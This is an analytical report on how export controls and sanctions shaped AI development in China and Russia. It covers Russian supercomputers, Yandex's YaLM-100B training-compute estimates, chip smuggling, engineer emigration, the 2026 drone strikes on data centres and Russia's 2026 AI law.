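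But Huawei no longer lacks customers. Some buyers now wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, and extra demand can't increase supply much until SMIC has better machines, which the American controls also restrict. In the short run, the controls have probably done more for Chinese chip design and software than for the number of chips China can make. This could change if Chinese toolmakers manage to replace the machines the United States cut off. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that supply could start to catch up with demand in 2027, after four years of work on replacements.

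Beijing's own import limits also weaken Huang's argument. Selling more Nvidia chips can keep China dependent only if its government lets companies buy them. Since 2025 it has mostly refused, and it turned away most of the H200 chips the United States offered.

DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In mid-November it limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training. If V5 comes close to the best American models, it will be the first strong evidence that a Chinese laboratory can approach the frontier mainly on Chinese hardware.

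## Could Russia have built a frontier model before the sanctions of 2022?

Russia was already well behind the frontier when Western governments imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It had enough hardware to train a model like GPT-3, but not one like GPT-4. The search company Yandex released a GPT-3-class model in June 2022. Training a GPT-4-class model would have taken Yandex's largest cluster about 19 months under good conditions, and there is no sign that any Russian developer tried.

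### A large ambition and a small budget

Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). Two years later he approved a national strategy that runs to 2030, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy aims to put Russia among the world's leaders in AI, mainly with domestic technology. It mentions research towards artificial general intelligence, but most of the uses it lists are practical, such as predicting equipment failures and helping doctors read medical images.

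The government gave much of the planning to Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is state-controlled. The Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that Sber would draft the industry's "roadmap" and that Sber's chairman would co-chair the government's AI subcommittee with the economy minister. Sber, Yandex and several other large companies also formed an AI alliance.

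Estimates of public funding for the strategy differ. *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (Dubow, 2023), an opinion piece for *The Moscow Times*, puts it at 66 billion roubles ($1.02 billion). CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2022) describes draft resolutions that set aside $217 million for 2021 to 2023, or about $72 million a year. According to Stanford HAI, the US government spent an average of $1.7 billion a year on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, and China's guidance funds put nearly $8 billion a year into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

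Subsidies and private investment are not directly comparable, and the Russian resolutions covered only one set of subsidies. But even if Russia had spent the whole $1.02 billion in 2022, that would have equaled about 2% of that year's private investment in American AI companies and 8% of private investment in Chinese ones.

The $217 million would have covered a GPT-4-sized training run at 2022 list prices. The ministry planned to give it to non-profit organisations, which would build platforms for pilot projects, fund small companies and run hackathons. A Russian think tank, in a report that CSET also translated, concluded that the country's AI industry was lagging and recommended spending three to five times as much on research.

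### Five machines with Nvidia chips

Sber and Yandex owned five of the world's hundred fastest supercomputers in November 2021, according to TOP500 (2021), which ranks machines by a standard speed test.

| Machine | Owner | Nvidia chips | World rank | Test speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100s | 19 | 21.5 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100s | 36 | 16.0 |
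| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100s | 40 | 12.8 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | about 792 A100s | 43 | 12.0 |
| Christofari | Sber | about 1,200 V100s | 72 | 6.7 |

The chip counts for Yandex's machines come from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and two pages on the Moscow technology site ICT.Moscow, *Galushkin* (2021) and *Lyapunov* (2021). Sber's counts are calculated from TOP500's core counts, which include the processing units inside each Nvidia chip. The result for Christofari Neo is consistent with Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo*, which reports more than 700 chips.

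These machines lifted Russia from 11th to 8th in the world for total supercomputer performance, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021). Universities contributed little to the rise, since Moscow State University's machine ranked only 241st. The ranking makes Russia look somewhat stronger than it was, because Perlmutter, a US government research machine in California, scored slightly higher on its own than the five Russian machines did together. TOP500 is also only a rough guide to AI hardware, since its test uses more precise arithmetic than training needs and companies don't have to enter their clusters.

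Nvidia supplied the AI chips in all five machines and built both of Sber's as complete systems, as TOP500's page on SberCloud shows. Yandex and its partners had started making servers in Russia, but Russian Search News reports that these used processors from the American companies AMD and Intel. Russia had no factory that could make an A100 and no equivalent of Huawei's Ascend chips. The strategy's goal of technological independence had not visibly changed the hardware that mattered most for training.

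The next table shows how long these machines would have needed for three well-known training runs at 40% of their peak speed.

| Hardware | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari (2019) | 2 months | 16 months | 11 years |
| Chervonenkis (2021) | 18 days | 5 months | 3 years |
| All five machines as one | 6 days | 6½ weeks | 1 year |

Nobody could have used all five supercomputers as one machine, because they were in different places and had different owners. Yandex kept Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in the town of Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir, and the other two belonged to its competitor Sber.

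Christofari, the oldest machine, had perhaps the best chance of producing a frontier model. Sber had it in 2019, the year before OpenAI published GPT-3, and it used the same type of chip as OpenAI, the V100. On paper, Sber could have trained GPT-3 in two months and owned the most advanced language model in the world. It would also have needed engineers with experience at that scale and a reason to commit the whole machine to a model that might not work. The US government owned a far larger V100 machine, Summit, and didn't train such a model on it either.

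Yandex's machines appeared on the list 18 months after GPT-3 came out and five months before Google announced PaLM. Chervonenkis could have matched PaLM's training compute in about five months, but only if Yandex had kept its chips as busy as the best American developers did.

### YaLM-100B, counted two ways

Sber began training Russian versions of GPT-3 in 2020, after OpenAI published the design. The largest had about 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. To reach the GPT-3 class, Sber would have had to train it on about 1.3 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, so it almost certainly fell short. Sber also released ruDALL-E, an open-source model that generates images from text. Its developer Sergei Markov discusses it in Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*.

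Yandex built a much larger model, YaLM-100B, and published its weights on 23 June 2022. In 2021 the company was already using its YaLM language models to produce and rank quick answers in its search engine and to help its voice assistant, Alice, hold a conversation. YaLM-100B had more parameters than any other GPT-like model licensed for commercial use, according to The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*. Rahman and colleagues identify Meta's OPT-175B, released the month before, as the first downloadable model to reach 10^23 FLOP, so YaLM-100B was probably the second.

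Yandex's *YaLM 100B* reports that the company trained the 100-billion-parameter model for 65 days on 800 A100s. Yandex's longer notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*, give the training data as 300 billion tokens. They don't include training dates, so the run may have ended after the invasion, but each of Yandex's three 2021 machines had enough chips for it.

The usual formula gives

6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^11) = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

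(Yandex used some of the text up to three times, but the 300 billion tokens already include the repeats.)

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run in seconds. At the usual 40% of peak speed, this gives

800 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (65 × 86,400) ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The second result is three times the first because the formula counts the arithmetic that the model required, while the hardware method estimates what the chips could have done in 65 days at 40% of their peak speed. Yandex reported every number in the formula, but the 40% is an assumption and is probably wrong here. The two results would agree if the chips ran at about 13% of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and recommends counting operations when possible because hardware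 estimates depend on this guess.

Several things could explain the low figure. The formula leaves out calculations that chips repeat to save memory. If Yandex's chips did this, as Inspur's did, they were working at about 17% of peak. The 65 days may include crashes and restarts, and Yandex's engineers wrote articles about how they had sped up and stabilised the training. They also used DeepSpeed, Microsoft's free software for splitting a model across many chips, which can leave chips idle until data arrives.

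Yandex's run would have taken three weeks at 40% of peak speed. Meta and Inspur had kept their chips more than three times as busy as Yandex did on models of similar size. At Yandex's rate, matching PaLM on Chervonenkis would have taken about 15 months instead of five. Yandex had shown that it could finish a very large training run, but it had a lot to learn about training efficiently.

The lower figure, 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is the better estimate. By that estimate, YaLM-100B was in the GPT-3 class, with 57% of GPT-3's training compute and slightly more than Naver's HyperCLOVA. GPT-4 used about 110 times as much compute as YaLM-100B, and the threshold for the GPT-4 class is 56 times YaLM-100B's total. Even by the higher, hardware-based estimate, YaLM-100B used about a thirty-sixth of GPT-4's compute.

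The model's quality is harder to judge because Yandex's notes include no test scores. Rahman and colleagues searched Russian-language websites for announcements, so they could have missed a larger Russian model from the same period only if its developer had kept it quiet.

### What Russia had and what it lacked

Russia had a strong tradition in the mathematics behind machine learning. Yandex's largest machine is named after Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked with Vladimir Vapnik in Moscow on the theory of when a system can learn reliably from examples. According to the 2019 strategy, Russian teams regularly win international student competitions in mathematics and programming. These are good reasons to expect capable engineers, but winning competitions is weak evidence that a country has people who can run a thousand chips for two months.

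Russia was already having trouble keeping AI specialists before the much larger emigration of 2022. When Russia adopted its national AI strategy in 2019, the head of a Russian industry group warned that it struggled to retain talented young specialists, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Putin had raised the same concern that May.

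Yandex and Sber also had products that a language model could improve. Russia was one of the few countries outside the United States and China with its own search engine that could compete with Google, and that search engine gave Yandex both customers and training text. Almost half of YaLM-100B's training text came from web pages in Yandex's search index. Yandex's engineers cut about 100 terabytes of pages to one terabyte by removing near-copies, very short or very long texts, and repetitive sites such as online shops. They also trained a classifier to recognise good writing, using pages linked in Russian tweets that got at least one reply.

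Even so, YaLM-100B had little Russian text for its size. It was trained on about 225 billion tokens of Russian, including repeats, which made up three quarters of its training text. The rest came from the Pile, an English collection by EleutherAI. The total was about 300 billion tokens, or three per parameter. To match Chinchilla's ratio, it would have needed about 2 trillion.

Dubow considers it a fundamental problem that Russian makes up only about 5% of online text. He is right that this limits a model meant to learn mostly from Russian sources, which matters to a government worried about English-language influence. It was much less of an obstacle to building a capable model, since Russian developers could download English text as easily as anyone else.

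Money and chips were more serious limits. Sber could probably have afforded a training run the size of GPT-4's, but Russia had no cloud company on the American scale. Yandex depended on Nvidia for the chips in its clusters and on foreign investors for part of its capital, which it raised through a Dutch parent company listed on Nasdaq.

Russian companies may also have been slow to see what language models could do. In Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article for the independent news outlet The Bell, developers say that serious work on these models began only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. YaLM-100B contradicts this, since few companies would use 800 A100s for two months on a project they didn't take seriously. But the article's claim that nobody had bought expensive chips in advance fits the size of the Russian clusters.

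To finish a training run at the GPT-4-class threshold in 75 days, a developer would have needed nearly eight times as many A100s as Chervonenkis had and almost three times as many as all five Russian machines together. To get that many before Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, Yandex or Sber would have had to order them in 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT gave companies an obvious commercial reason to do so.

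## What did the sanctions do to Russian AI?

Western sanctions stopped Russian companies from ordering AI chips in bulk months before ChatGPT gave them a commercial reason to do so. Neither Yandex nor Sber had ordered enough chips before the war to build an equivalent of GPT-4 by March 2023, so the sanctions can't explain why Russia lacked one then. Their effect grew afterwards, as American and Chinese companies built much larger clusters. Apart from the sanctions, the war drove many engineers abroad, and in October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a data centre that housed two of Russia's best supercomputers.

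### What the measures did

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US government announced export controls on Russia. Companies now needed a licence to send Russia most kinds of semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment, and officials would refuse nearly every application. The European Union adopted a similar ban a day later. The American controls also covered many foreign-made goods, under a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Russia.

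These rules blocked several ways for Russian companies to get chips. Nvidia could no longer sell A100s to Yandex, and distributors in other countries couldn't legally resell them to Yandex either, because the American controls still apply after a chip is first sold. TSMC, which had made some of the leading Russian-designed chips, also stopped shipping to Russia. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan promptly announced their own bans, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished.

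The controls on Russia were much stricter than the later ones on China. The ban on Russia covered slower chips too, so Russian companies could never legally buy an equivalent of the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

Bank sanctions made it harder for Sber to pay foreign suppliers. The US Treasury first ordered American banks to close the accounts they held for Sber, then in April 2022 froze its American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. In June the EU cut Sber off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Foreign sellers also risked being sanctioned themselves, and *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) reports that this made companies in China and India wary of supplying Russia.

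Renting chips abroad became difficult too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped taking new cloud customers in Russia in March 2022. Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B on rented chips, which shows that a country with money but little hardware could train a large model this way.

### How many chips still arrived?

Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI development were 84% lower in 2024 than before the invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data. Over roughly the same period, the share that came from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% to 92%.

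China and Hong Kong's share of these imports rose because the other suppliers had almost disappeared. Recorded imports from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third, so the rising share doesn't show that China replaced those suppliers. Suppose Russia imported 100 units of these goods in 2021, of which 22 came from China and Hong Kong and 78 from everywhere else. On that scale, it imported 16 units in 2024, about 15 from China and Hong Kong and about one from everywhere else.

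Trade data miss smuggled and mislabelled goods, so the real fall was probably smaller than 84%. But Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a study by a Ukrainian think tank, finds that sanctioned microelectronics cost Russian buyers double the pre-war price. If the Journal's figure measures the value of the imports, the number of chips fell by more than that figure. Russia was buying less while other countries were buying far more, so its share of the world's computing power must have shrunk faster than its imports did.

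The chips that did reach Russia came through intermediaries in third countries, slowly and in small lots. They came without support, and Nvidia doesn't honour warranties on chips imported this way. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes that a single fault could force a company to replace the whole machine. So a careful buyer had to pay for spare machines on top of the higher price.

Kontur estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips of all kinds has reached Russia since 2022, from more than 6,000 companies. That is an average of less than $700,000 per company over four years. Chips clearly get past the controls, and 69% of the 174 components Kontur traced in three types of Russian drone were of American origin.

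The same leaks were much less useful for training AI. A drone maker needs only a handful of chips for each drone and can buy them from different sellers in different months, but a large training run needs thousands of matching chips, with the right servers and fast links between them, all at the same time. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now works in London, told the Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

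Kontur also criticises how governments have applied sanctions to individual companies, and calls for tighter ones. Of the 106 Russian AI companies and institutions it identified, 38 had not been sanctioned anywhere, and only nine had been sanctioned by all four of the United States, the EU, Britain and Ukraine. These gaps matter more for payments and foreign partnerships than for the supply of chips, because the export controls apply to every buyer in Russia, whether or not a government has sanctioned it individually.

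### Does Sber have 9,000 GPUs?

Sber may have acquired more GPUs than the trade data suggest. An AI expert with close ties to Sber's AI team told Dobrynin that the company had gathered about 9,000 since February 2022. Dobrynin's employer, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, could not confirm the number, and the article doesn't give the type of chip. If the number is right, Sber obtained more chips under sanctions than Sber and Yandex together had in their five leading supercomputers before the war.

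The most useful thing to ask is what so many chips could train. If all 9,000 were A100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform

9,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.12 × 10^18 operations a second.

GPT-4's estimated training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so repeating that run would take

(2 × 10^25) ÷ (1.12 × 10^18) ≈ 1.8 × 10^7 seconds,

or about seven months. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest that Epoch AI has estimated, would take about 14 years.

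These times depend heavily on the assumptions. The table also includes a pessimistic case, which assumes chip utilization as low as Yandex's seems to have been when it trained YaLM-100B, and an optimistic case, which assumes all the chips are H100s.

| Chips, in a single cluster | GPT-4's training compute | Largest published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 A100s at 40% of peak speed | 7 months | 14 years |
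| 9,000 A100s at 13% of peak speed | 21 months | 43 years |
| 9,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed | 2 months | 4½ years |

So Sber could perhaps have trained a GPT-4-class model by 2025, two years after OpenAI, if it had put all the chips it had gathered into one machine and used that machine for nothing else. Even in the optimistic case, it couldn't have attempted a training run as large as those at the current frontier.

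It probably didn't have such a machine. Bryanski's *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that Russia trains AI models on supercomputers that it built before the war and that run on older Nvidia chips. The two accounts are compatible if Sber's new chips are spread over several data centres and used to answer queries to its chatbot, GigaChat, which doesn't require thousands of linked chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes Sber's hardware as a mixture of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and some Russian products, which would be awkward to combine in one training run.

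Sber could also have built a cluster and kept quiet about it, since it has good reason not to advertise sanctioned hardware. Or the expert may have been wrong. Either way, the quantity was small by the standards of the leading companies. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024, about 55 times as many as Sber had supposedly gathered in three years.

### The engineers who left

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022, roughly a tenth of its technology workforce. Many left right after the invasion, and more followed when the government announced a military mobilisation that September. Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, acknowledged the departures in a Reuters interview but said, without giving figures, that people were coming back for new opportunities (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, 2024, *Russia will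 boost AI clout despite West's sanctions*). The Journal reports that Russian officials said the 100,000 had not returned.

The total is a poor measure of how many AI workers left, since most of those people built websites, banking software and the like. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, told the Journal that 70–80% of Russia's most talented AI workers had left. The article doesn't explain how she arrived at this estimate, which may be too high because emigrants tend to know other emigrants.

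A country can lose its ability to build large models without losing many people. In Cottier's study of GPT-3 and its imitators, the core team was 25 people at OpenAI and 11 at Meta. Sber released the image generator Kandinsky in the summer of 2022, and soon afterwards many of the specialists behind it had left Russia. One of the developers joked to Dobrynin's source that almost all of Russia's best people in image generation were in one rented flat in Yerevan, Armenia. He soon found a job at a Western company.

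### How Yandex became two companies

Before the war, Yandex had a Dutch parent company and foreign shareholders, but most of its business was in Russia. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in February 2022. In 2024 the parent company sold the Russian business, including the search engine and language models, to a group of Russian investors. It kept several businesses abroad and renamed itself Nebius Group. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, runs it.

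Nebius rents out AI computing power, and in 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, the economist Aleksei Kiselev argues that sanctions would have prevented any company based in Russia from winning that contract, as would the fear that Russian agencies could demand access to customers' data.

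The division of Yandex is the closest thing to an experiment on what the sanctions did. Nebius, the part outside Russia, could buy Nvidia's latest chips and raise money from American investors, while the part inside Russia kept its machines from 2021. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sanctions, because Nebius also escaped Russian law, the mobilisation and a small home market. Nor does it show that an unsanctioned Yandex would have built a frontier model, since Nebius chose to sell computing power to the companies that build them.

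### Could China supply the chips?

German Gref, Sber's chief executive, went to China with Putin in May 2026 to ask for help. He told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips but didn't name a type, Reuters reported. A person who knew about the discussions later told Bryanski that they had been inconclusive.

Gref's timing was bad, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Sber most likely wanted chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 family, which Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were also trying to buy. ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. The version on sale in May was designed mainly for running finished models, and Huawei didn't expect to ship the training version until the last quarter of the year. A deal would therefore have helped Sber run models for its users before it helped Sber train new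 ones.

Sber also bought into Russian chipmaking in January 2026, when it paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9% of Element, the country's largest electronics producer. But Element mostly makes components for weapons and industry. Chipmakers label manufacturing generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and TSMC made the A100 on a 7-nanometre process in 2020. Russian manufacturers hope to reach 28 nanometres by 2030, according to the Journal, or 65, according to Tom's Hardware. Even at 28 nanometres, a Russian factory would be several generations behind the one that made the A100.

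### The attacks of October 2026

The sanctions also make it harder for Russia to replace the chips it loses. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone attack on 8 October 2026 started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo and halted all operations there. The site housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which together contained 2,688 A100s. That was almost three-fifths of the A100s in the five machines that Yandex and Sber had on the 2021 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

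It isn't known whether the two machines survived. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* rates their chances as low because the fire was so large, but that is an outsider's guess. The drones may not have been aimed at Yandex, since the data centre occupies part of a sanctioned machine-tool factory.

Six days later, drones hit Russia's largest data centre, Sber's site in Balakovo, where the company plans to open the country's biggest supercomputer in 2027. Sber said its services were running normally, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026), which also reports three attacks on Yandex's data centres in the previous week. Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian attacks, which had hit the Ukrainian data centres of at least eight companies since late September.

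An American or even a Chinese company could replace 2,688 A100s fairly easily, because the chips were six years old and together had the computing power of only about 850 H100s. Yandex would have to find replacements through intermediaries or do without. By then Chervonenkis would have ranked only 101st in the world on the standard speed test, down from 19th in 2021, but it was still among the best training machines Russia was known to have.

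### Data centres abroad, and Kazakhstan

Putin signed a decree on 2 November 2026 that lets Russian companies use computing power in other countries. CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026) reports that the use must be temporary, a government subcommittee must approve it, and the Federal Security Service (FSB) must agree. A separate law still forbids companies to store Russians' personal data abroad. The decree also requires private data centres in Russia to reserve 10% of their capacity, which the subcommittee can assign to other services at a day's notice.

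The decree is an emergency measure to keep websites and online services running, and CNews's account of it doesn't mention training AI models. In principle, though, a company that can rent servers abroad could rent better chips than it can buy at home, as Chinese developers have done in Malaysia.

Kazakhstan is the most obvious place to try. Russian companies operate there freely, and the country is on good terms with both the West and China. At Sber's annual AI conference on 26 November 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. A month earlier, Tokayev had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in Astana. During that visit Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, announced a $2 billion AI centre and said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

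A typical B300 server holds eight chips, so the order could come to 2,400 chips, or about 6,000 H100s if each counts as two and a half. Sber's rumoured 9,000 GPUs would equal about 2,800 H100s if they were A100s. The Kazakh company's first order would then give it about twice the computing power that Russia's largest bank had supposedly gathered in three years.

Russian companies are unlikely to get much of it. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship and cut his business ties with Russia in 2022, and renting chips to a sanctioned bank would put his supply from Nvidia at risk. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access also covers Russian companies, because Russia is under a US arms embargo. A data centre could therefore rent them only about 760 H100s' worth of computing power before its suppliers needed an American licence.

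There isn't much ordinary capacity to rent either. Pravda.Ru's *Russian Firms Seek Data Center Capacity in Kazakhstan Amid Domestic Saturation* says the national telecoms company's data centres are 95% full and a planned complex with American chips is meant for an American tenant. Pravda.Ru isn't very reliable, but it names its two sources, both industry managers, who say Russian companies mainly want backup storage and copies of critical services. Sber and Yandex haven't said whether they will move anything.

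### Six months behind, or twelve?

Sber's managers have regularly estimated how far Russian models are behind, and their estimates have become less cheerful.

| Date | Speaker | Behind China | Behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Alexander Vedyakhin | 6–9 months | 6–9 months |
| November 2025 | Alexander Vedyakhin | 6–9 months | 6–9 months |
| September 2026 | German Gref | about 6 months | about 12 months |
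| October 2026 | Anton Frolov | about 6 months | about 12 months |

In 2024 Vedyakhin said the gap could close quickly. He said Russia would not try to compete in building giant data centres and would make up for its shortage of computing power with talented engineers. A year later he still put the gap at six to nine months, but he told Reuters that the gap in computing power was likely to grow, as The Kathmandu Post (2025) reported.

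Gref was blunter on 23 September 2026. He said Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, which were themselves half a year behind American ones, and he was afraid the lag would persist. He blamed it only on a lack of computing power, and the Russian news site Realnoe Vremya quotes him as reasoning that whoever can run the most experiments in parallel wins. Two weeks later Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, gave the state broadcaster Vesti the same figures and also blamed access to chips. He didn't think the lag was fatal, and said following behind let Sber develop its models for far less money.

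Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, also agreed at a conference in late September that Russian developers were short of computing power. Business FM reported that participants accepted that Russia was behind the United States and China and expected the gap to widen. Another Yandex manager, Valery Stromov, has said that investment in Western models was 20 to 30 times what Yandex put into Alice AI, according to the local news site ProKazan.

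If the managers' estimates are right, Russia's lag behind the United States grew by three to six months in less than two years. But none of them explained how they measured it, and all had reasons to choose their words carefully. In 2024 Vedyakhin was promoting Russia's prospects. By 2026 Sber wanted chips, and blaming the hardware reflected better on its staff than any other explanation. Gref also exaggerated when he said that Chinese companies faced practically no limits on computing power. His estimate of the gap between China and the United States is close to what outside tests found that autumn, but no equally good measurement exists for Russia.

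The available rankings are less favorable to Russian models than Sber's estimates. In December 2025, the Journal found that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of the voting website Arena, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Some leading Russian models are also built on Chinese open-weight models. For those, a lag of six months may mostly reflect how long it takes to adapt a Chinese model, not how long Russia would need to build one itself.

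The government's account is much rosier. The day after Gref spoke, deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told an interviewer that Russian models beat foreign ones in some areas. According to the newspaper Vedomosti, his evidence was that more than half of Russia's AI users choose domestic models. They may well do so because foreign services are hard to reach and pay for from Russia.

### How much of this was the sanctions?

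The sanctions caused most of Russia's chip shortage. Yandex installed more than 3,700 A100s in 2021, when Nvidia still sold to it, and no known Russian training cluster has matched them since. Sber and Yandex had the money to buy more, and ChatGPT's release gave them a reason to. Without export controls, they would almost certainly have ordered newer chips in 2023.

Even without sanctions, Russia probably wouldn't have reached the frontier. South Korea has faced no sanctions, has its own large technology companies and makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, yet its A.X K1 model used only about a fifth of the compute needed to reach the GPT-4 class. Russia would probably have ended up in a similar position, with better models than it has now and a much smaller deficit, but nothing on the scale of the leading American models.

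Emigration was mainly a result of the war. The two waves followed the invasion and the mobilisation, and people afraid of being sent to the front would have left even if Russia had plenty of GPUs. Sanctions gave AI specialists in particular another reason to leave, because someone who wants to train large models has to go where the chips are. The drone strikes were entirely a result of the war, although the sanctions make the damage hard to repair.

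Russia's research budgets were small before the sanctions. Kiselev notes that research spending as a share of the economy has barely changed since 2010, and he blames weak property rights and courts, which discourage people from building companies that the state might take. He goes too far when he says that governments run by a small circle are bound to stagnate technologically, since China's government is nearly as concentrated and China has not stagnated. His point about property does fit Yandex, whose founder built his next company in the Netherlands.

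The war and the sanctions then made money scarcer by cutting Russian companies off from foreign investors. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Vedyakhin says investment in AI start-ups has still kept growing, which is possible because it started from such a low level.

The home market is also small. Yandex's cloud division estimates Russian companies' demand for AI at about 36 billion roubles (roughly $430 million). That is about what a single leading training run cost in 2025. If the sanctions ended, Sber and Yandex could order chips within weeks. But they would struggle to earn back the cost of a frontier model from Russian customers, and many of the engineers they would need now have jobs elsewhere.

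## What do Russia's own rules demand, and how far does it rely on foreign models?

Russia adopted its first law specifically on AI models in July 2026. Under the law, the government will support models it recognises as Russian and may require their use for sensitive work. The law doesn't ban foreign models or require permission to train new models. Most of the country's well-known models would fail the stricter of the law's two definitions of a Russian model, because their developers started from the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from China's Alibaba.

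### From a light regime to a law

In the early 2020s the Russian government mainly tried to encourage AI. The 2019 decree that approved the national strategy told the government to draw up a federal AI project, report to Putin every year and set aside money in each budget up to 2030, as CSET's translation shows. A 2020 law let companies in Moscow test AI under relaxed rules, and the industry's 2021 code of ethics was voluntary. Developers still had to obey general laws on personal data and on what people may publish, and the publishing laws became much harsher after the invasion of Ukraine. The direction of AI regulation was still open in 2025, when three Sberbank employees, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), published an article called *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*

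The first draft of a general AI law appeared on 18 March 2026. It covered the development, introduction and use of all AI systems, according to the law firm BGP Litigation. Businesses and a presidential council on civil law objected, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the May version, in which the government dropped the limits on training data. In June the government also dropped compulsory labels on AI-generated content and postponed deciding who is liable for a model's mistakes, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

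The remaining text was a framework of 13 articles. Putin signed it in late July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities haven't yet set any penalties for breaking it.

The law covers "large foundation models", which have at least 1 billion parameters, can do many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. That is a low threshold, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and a 1-billion-parameter model fits on a phone. But the main duties, such as taking security measures and keeping technical documentation, apply only to developers whose models have one of two special statuses. A company that doesn't want either status can offer a chatbot to the public without the safety assessment that China requires.

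### What makes a model Russian?

The government plans to start granting the two statuses, "sovereign" and "national", in March 2027. The table takes the legal requirements from Pepeliaev Group's summary, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The minimum cluster size is from draft rules of 27 November, as reported in Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*.

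| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company; the Russian state, or Russians with no other citizenship, control over half the votes | The same |
| Control of the design | The developer, at every stage | The developer decides the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None, and the developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | Allowed under an open-source licence |
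| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | The same |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Smallest cluster (draft) | 4 exaflops | 1 exaflop |

An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so the national minimum equals about 3,200 A100s at peak speed and the sovereign minimum about 12,800. The larger cluster, running at 40% of peak speed, could train a GPT-4-class model in about ten weeks.

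Russia has no known training cluster that large. Yandex's Chervonenkis had about half an exaflop before the drone attack on its data centre, and the five leading Russian machines of 2021 together had about 1.6 exaflops. Sber's rumoured 9,000 GPUs would pass the sovereign minimum if they were all H100s in one cluster, but not if they were A100s. The requirement would be easier to meet if officials counted 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast.

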